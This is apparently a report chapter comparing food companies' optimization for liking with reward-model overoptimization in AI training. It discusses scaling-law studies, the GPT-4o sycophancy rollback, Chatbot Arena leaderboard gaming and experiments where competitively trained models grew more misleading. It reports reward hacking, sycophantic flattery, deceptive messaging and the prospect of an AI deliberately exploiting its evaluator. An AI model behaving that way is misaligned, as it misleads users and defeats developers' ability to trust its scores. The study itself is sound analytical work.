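Mexico's tax, advertising limits and a label that a company chooses to accept mostly leave the product unchanged. They make it more expensive, less visible or less appealing, but the buyer still has to turn it down. These measures are worthwhile for sweets, which may have no recipe that is both healthy and recognizably a sweet. But they help least the people who already know a product is bad for them and buy it anyway, such as smokers who have read the warning on every packet for 30 years.

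## How far does the comparison with AI reward models hold?

Food companies have people score recipes and keep the ones that score well. AI companies do much the same with a chatbot's answers, but they often train a second model to imitate the people's judgements, then tune the chatbot to score well with that model. An AI developer can therefore make mistakes because the imitation is poor, while a food company's mistakes come mostly from the limits of human judgement itself.

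### Training a model to imitate human judges

A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a reward model on them, which gives any answer a single number as its score. For answers A and B with scores s_A and s_B, the reward model predicts

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

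If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that the person chose A is 73%. Training then pushes the two scores slightly further apart if the person chose A, or closer together, nearly three times as strongly, if the person chose B.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer uses the scores to change the language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each round starts from the model as changed by the previous round, so its answers can end up unlike any that people judged.

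The comparison with AI reward models adds a third quantity to the report's notation. Let r̂ be the reward model's score, r the approval of real people, and w what is good for them. Optimization can raise r̂ while r falls, or raise r while w falls.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured the first of these failures in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and measured how the gold reward changed.

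They measured the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which shows how far a new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL = sum over all answers of (new probability) × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model gives answer A or answer B, each half the time, and training changes this to 80% A and 20% B. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero.

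For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The number α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain wears away. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

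For reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues think R falls mainly because optimization produces answers outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra words have stopped helping.

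Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere and worked out how much the amount of human data matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in methods that learn directly from people's choices, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

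√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data raises this limit by only 40%. Optimizing much beyond K = ln M brings little more gain and risks a fall.

Their experiments fit this formula well, though plain ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The final judge was again a large model rather than people. Both studies therefore measure how r̂ departs from a stand-in for r, and neither measures w. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

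### Two hills that look alike

A graph of liking against sugar shows something different from a graph of gold reward against optimization, although both curves rise and then fall. Their similar shape doesn't make the bliss point an early example of over-optimization.

The sugar graph shows the tasters' own scores. When a drink becomes too sweet, the panel says so, and the company goes back to the better recipe. On the over-optimization graph, the score the developer is using keeps rising while something the developer isn't measuring falls, so the developer sees no reason in the scores to stop.

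In the over-iced bun example from the section on markets, the buyer's true gain peaks at two units of icing and her apparent gain peaks at four. Between those points, adding icing is over-optimization because it raises her apparent gain while lowering her true gain. Past four units, even the apparent gain falls, and any bakery that tests its buns will notice. Finding the bliss point therefore doesn't show whether a company has gone too far or stopped in time.

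### Thirty-one recipes and a lucky winner

KL divergence also gives a rough idea of how hard a company searches. Picking the best of n random samples has a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The Dr Pepper project tested 31 formulas for the regular drink. For n = 31, the KL divergence is 3.43 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats. In the example above, where the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, that would already give 86% of the largest possible gain, and the gain would still be rising.

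Reaching 25 nats the same way would require picking the best of about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can move a model that far with fewer samples because each step starts from the last. A single tasting programme is a mild search by comparison, but a company that repeats it for decades can also move a product far from where it started.

This is only an illustration, because Moskowitz's team spaced its formulas deliberately rather than drawing them at random. Gao and colleagues also warn that nats don't measure the same amount of optimization across methods, since reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain.

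Even a mild search tends to overrate its winner. Suppose the true liking for 31 recipes averages 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The top recipe will score about 6.74. If both vary along a bell curve, its expected true liking is

6.0 + 0.74 × 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.2²) = 6.51

The winner came first partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky. A company can correct for the luck by testing the winner again, as the green-tea cookie researchers did. Luck makes the winner look better than it is, but selecting harder doesn't lower its expected true liking. That happens only if the error in the score gets worse as the search goes on.

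### A chatbot that pleased its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behaviour called *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

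The GPT-4o case is closer to the food cases than the 2022 experiment is. Real users gave the approval, so the main failure was a mismatch between r and w. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up after one answer, like a rating after one sip, records only an immediate reaction.

OpenAI's account comes from the company itself and doesn't separate the effects of the changes. Independent data suggest that people's liking for agreement is weaker than the story implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

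| Collection | Who chose | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People recruited in five countries | 1.5 points |

Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The results can therefore depend heavily on who the judges are and what researchers ask them to judge.

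A small preference can still have a large effect once a developer optimizes for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 30% of its top-scoring answers do. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answers will triple the rate of flattery, even if flattering and honest answers have nearly the same average score.

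Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Prego found groups of customers with different favourite sauces, but a chatbot with a profile can fit its answer to one person, including that person's mistaken beliefs.

The best evidence that sycophantic AI harms people concerns advice about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across three experiments,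 the 2,405 participants rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic models more.

Those experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, so they don't show whether people stayed angry with their friends. Flattery may also have a bliss point, as sugar does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which strong agreement combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust, because people found it fake. If flattery has such a point, a company that tests carefully will stop at the amount users like best, which may still be more than is good for them.

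### Competing for votes and customers

Developers also compete for approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, before it released Llama 4.

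The researchers secretly entered the same model twice to measure the advantage. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so a company could gain those places by luck alone. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper has inconsistent figures for how much more a company could gain in simulation by entering many versions, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

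Companies can also train on the site's data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the change helped little on other tasks. Similarly, the makers of "light" cigarettes lowered the machine reading much more than the smoker's actual dose. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, but the duplicate test is simple enough for others to repeat.

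El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes AI systems less honest. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers, all played by another AI model, chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments:

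| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, training raised the share of misleading messages, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the changes were small. In the sales task, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 among 1,024 products. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but those figures come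 from different training methods.

El and Zou trained Llama on feedback from simulated customers, then checked one result with real people, who chose the trained model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment doesn't show that false claims caused this preference. El and Zou had no control model trained without audience feedback, so training itself, rather than the feedback, may explain part of the rise in misleading messages.

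### Pictures made for a monkey's neurons

Neuroscientists have run a more literal search against an evolved response. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded activity in V4, an area midway along the brain's visual pathway, while monkeys looked at pictures. They fitted an artificial neural network to predict how strongly each recording site would respond. They then had a computer adjust the pixels of new pictures to raise the predicted response, and showed the monkeys the results. At most sites, these pictures produced more activity than any natural picture the researchers had tried, typically by about 40%.

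Also in 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues ran their search directly on a neuron, without a model of it. They showed a monkey a set of computer-generated pictures, kept those that made the neuron fire most, and combined and altered them to make the next set. After many rounds, some pictures contained shapes like faces or bodies, while others were unrecognizable. This is the search loop from the first section, with a neuron in place of the taste panel. Bashivan's method is closer to training against a reward model, because it searched mostly on a computer and tested only the results on real neurons.

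Both experiments show that an evolved visual system can respond more strongly to an artificial picture than to natural ones, as Tinbergen's gulls did to a striped rod. But the neurons respond to shapes and textures, and nobody showed that the monkeys liked the pictures or wanted to keep looking at them.

Altered pictures can affect people's judgements too. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that changes designed to fool image-recognition software also led people to make more mistakes when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that much smaller changes can sway people even when they can look for as long as they like. In one test, people saw two nearly identical pictures, neither of which showed a cat, and were asked which looked more like one. They picked the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance,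 even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The effect was small, and people had to choose one of the two pictures even if they saw no difference. Influencing that choice is very different from making someone buy a biscuit. But the result does show that people share some weaknesses with artificial networks, so a designer could look for those weaknesses on a computer before testing anyone.

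### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer owns the reward model, so the developer can score as many answers as it likes and calculate how a small change to an answer would alter the score. A food company can't examine a taster's brain this way and has to learn from ratings and sales. The developer is in the same position as the food company when it relies on users pressing buttons for its signal.

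Computers can test AI reward models much faster than people can taste drinks. Moskowitz's team collected 3,904 tastings for Dr Pepper, while Aouad and colleagues evaluated their trained reward models on 8,192 answers to each of 128 requests, or more than a million answers. A weakness that appears once in 100,000 tries would probably show up in the million answers but not in the tastings.

A reward model that overrates long answers will keep doing so until someone retrains it, but people can change how they respond to a product. They can get bored, hear a warning, complain or vote for a tax. This protection is unreliable, because experience can also shift people's tastes towards a product, as it does with salt. Users who get used to constant agreement might come to find an honest answer rude, though the studies here don't test that.

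The harm also falls on different people. Fooling a reward model does no damage until someone uses the resulting system, whereas an over-sweetened biscuit can harm the same person who likes its taste. Some products also harm those who had no part in choosing them. A pug suffers because its owner likes how it looks, and when a chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel, the friend they quarrelled with may never get an apology.

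Unlike a biscuit, a capable AI system might learn how its evaluator works and deliberately exploit it, which could also make the AI case worse. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, so those formulas are a poor guide to how such a system would behave.

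### Which remedies carry over

AI developers and food companies, or the governments that regulate them, already use some of the same remedies:

| Remedy | For an AI system | For a consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Get fresh judgements | Retrain the reward model on new answers | Make the predicted recipe and taste it |
| Limit the search | Penalize distance from the starting model | Cap an ingredient, such as nicotine |
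| Penalize a known excess | Take off points for length | Tax sugar |
| Use several judges | Combine several reward models | Use several taste panels |
| Check with a different measure | Test for sycophancy before launch | Measure how much people eat |

In both product design and AI training, new human judgements work well when the problem is a poor prediction of what people like, because they bring r̂ back towards r. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, with smaller benefits each time. New judgements can't help when people like something that is bad for them, because the same mistake will be in those judgements too.

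The limits used in AI training apply only partly to product design. In the 2022 experiment, penalizing distance from the starting model had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Staying close to the starting point is useful if that point is good and the problems come later. A food company's old recipe may already be bad for people, so a government has to base its limit on what the ingredient does to them.

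Penalizing one feature encourages developers and companies to look for another. British drink makers cut sugar to just under 5 g, and Chilean manufacturers replaced some of it with sweeteners. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that correcting for length didn't stop over-optimization and might have made it worse. A sugar tax can still be worthwhile because sugar itself does harm, whereas length is mostly a sign of padding.

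Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Separately trained reward models make somewhat different mistakes, and Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining them reduced over-optimization. But taste panels in five cities would all share an inborn liking for sweetness. Human raters of chatbots may similarly share a liking for agreement, though the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that choosing different raters can help.

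The most useful remedy to carry over is a final check with a measure that the search didn't use. In Hall's feeding trials, people ate several hundred extra calories a day, which pleasantness ratings would not have shown. OpenAI's expert testers likewise raised a concern that had not shown up in its user tests, and the company has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch. The check has to stay separate from the search, because it becomes another target once a company tunes its product to pass it. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every test result and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. The same rules would suit any product advertised with a test score.

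Giving the evaluator better information has had mixed results. Telling people what is wrong with a product is more useful than telling them who made it. Chile's food labels changed what people bought when they had misjudged a cereal, but in Cheng's experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI system did not reduce the advice's effect.

Competition limits what any of these measures can achieve if only one company adopts it. A chatbot that disagrees more may lose users to one that flatters them, just as a less salty soup may lose customers. A law could bind every company, but enforcing it would require something measurable. An inspector can measure the sugar in lemonade, but identifying sycophancy requires deciding whether the user was right, and people will disagree about that, as they do about what is good for a shopper. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built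 matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. That is probably good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but a company facing a fine could dispute many of the verdicts.
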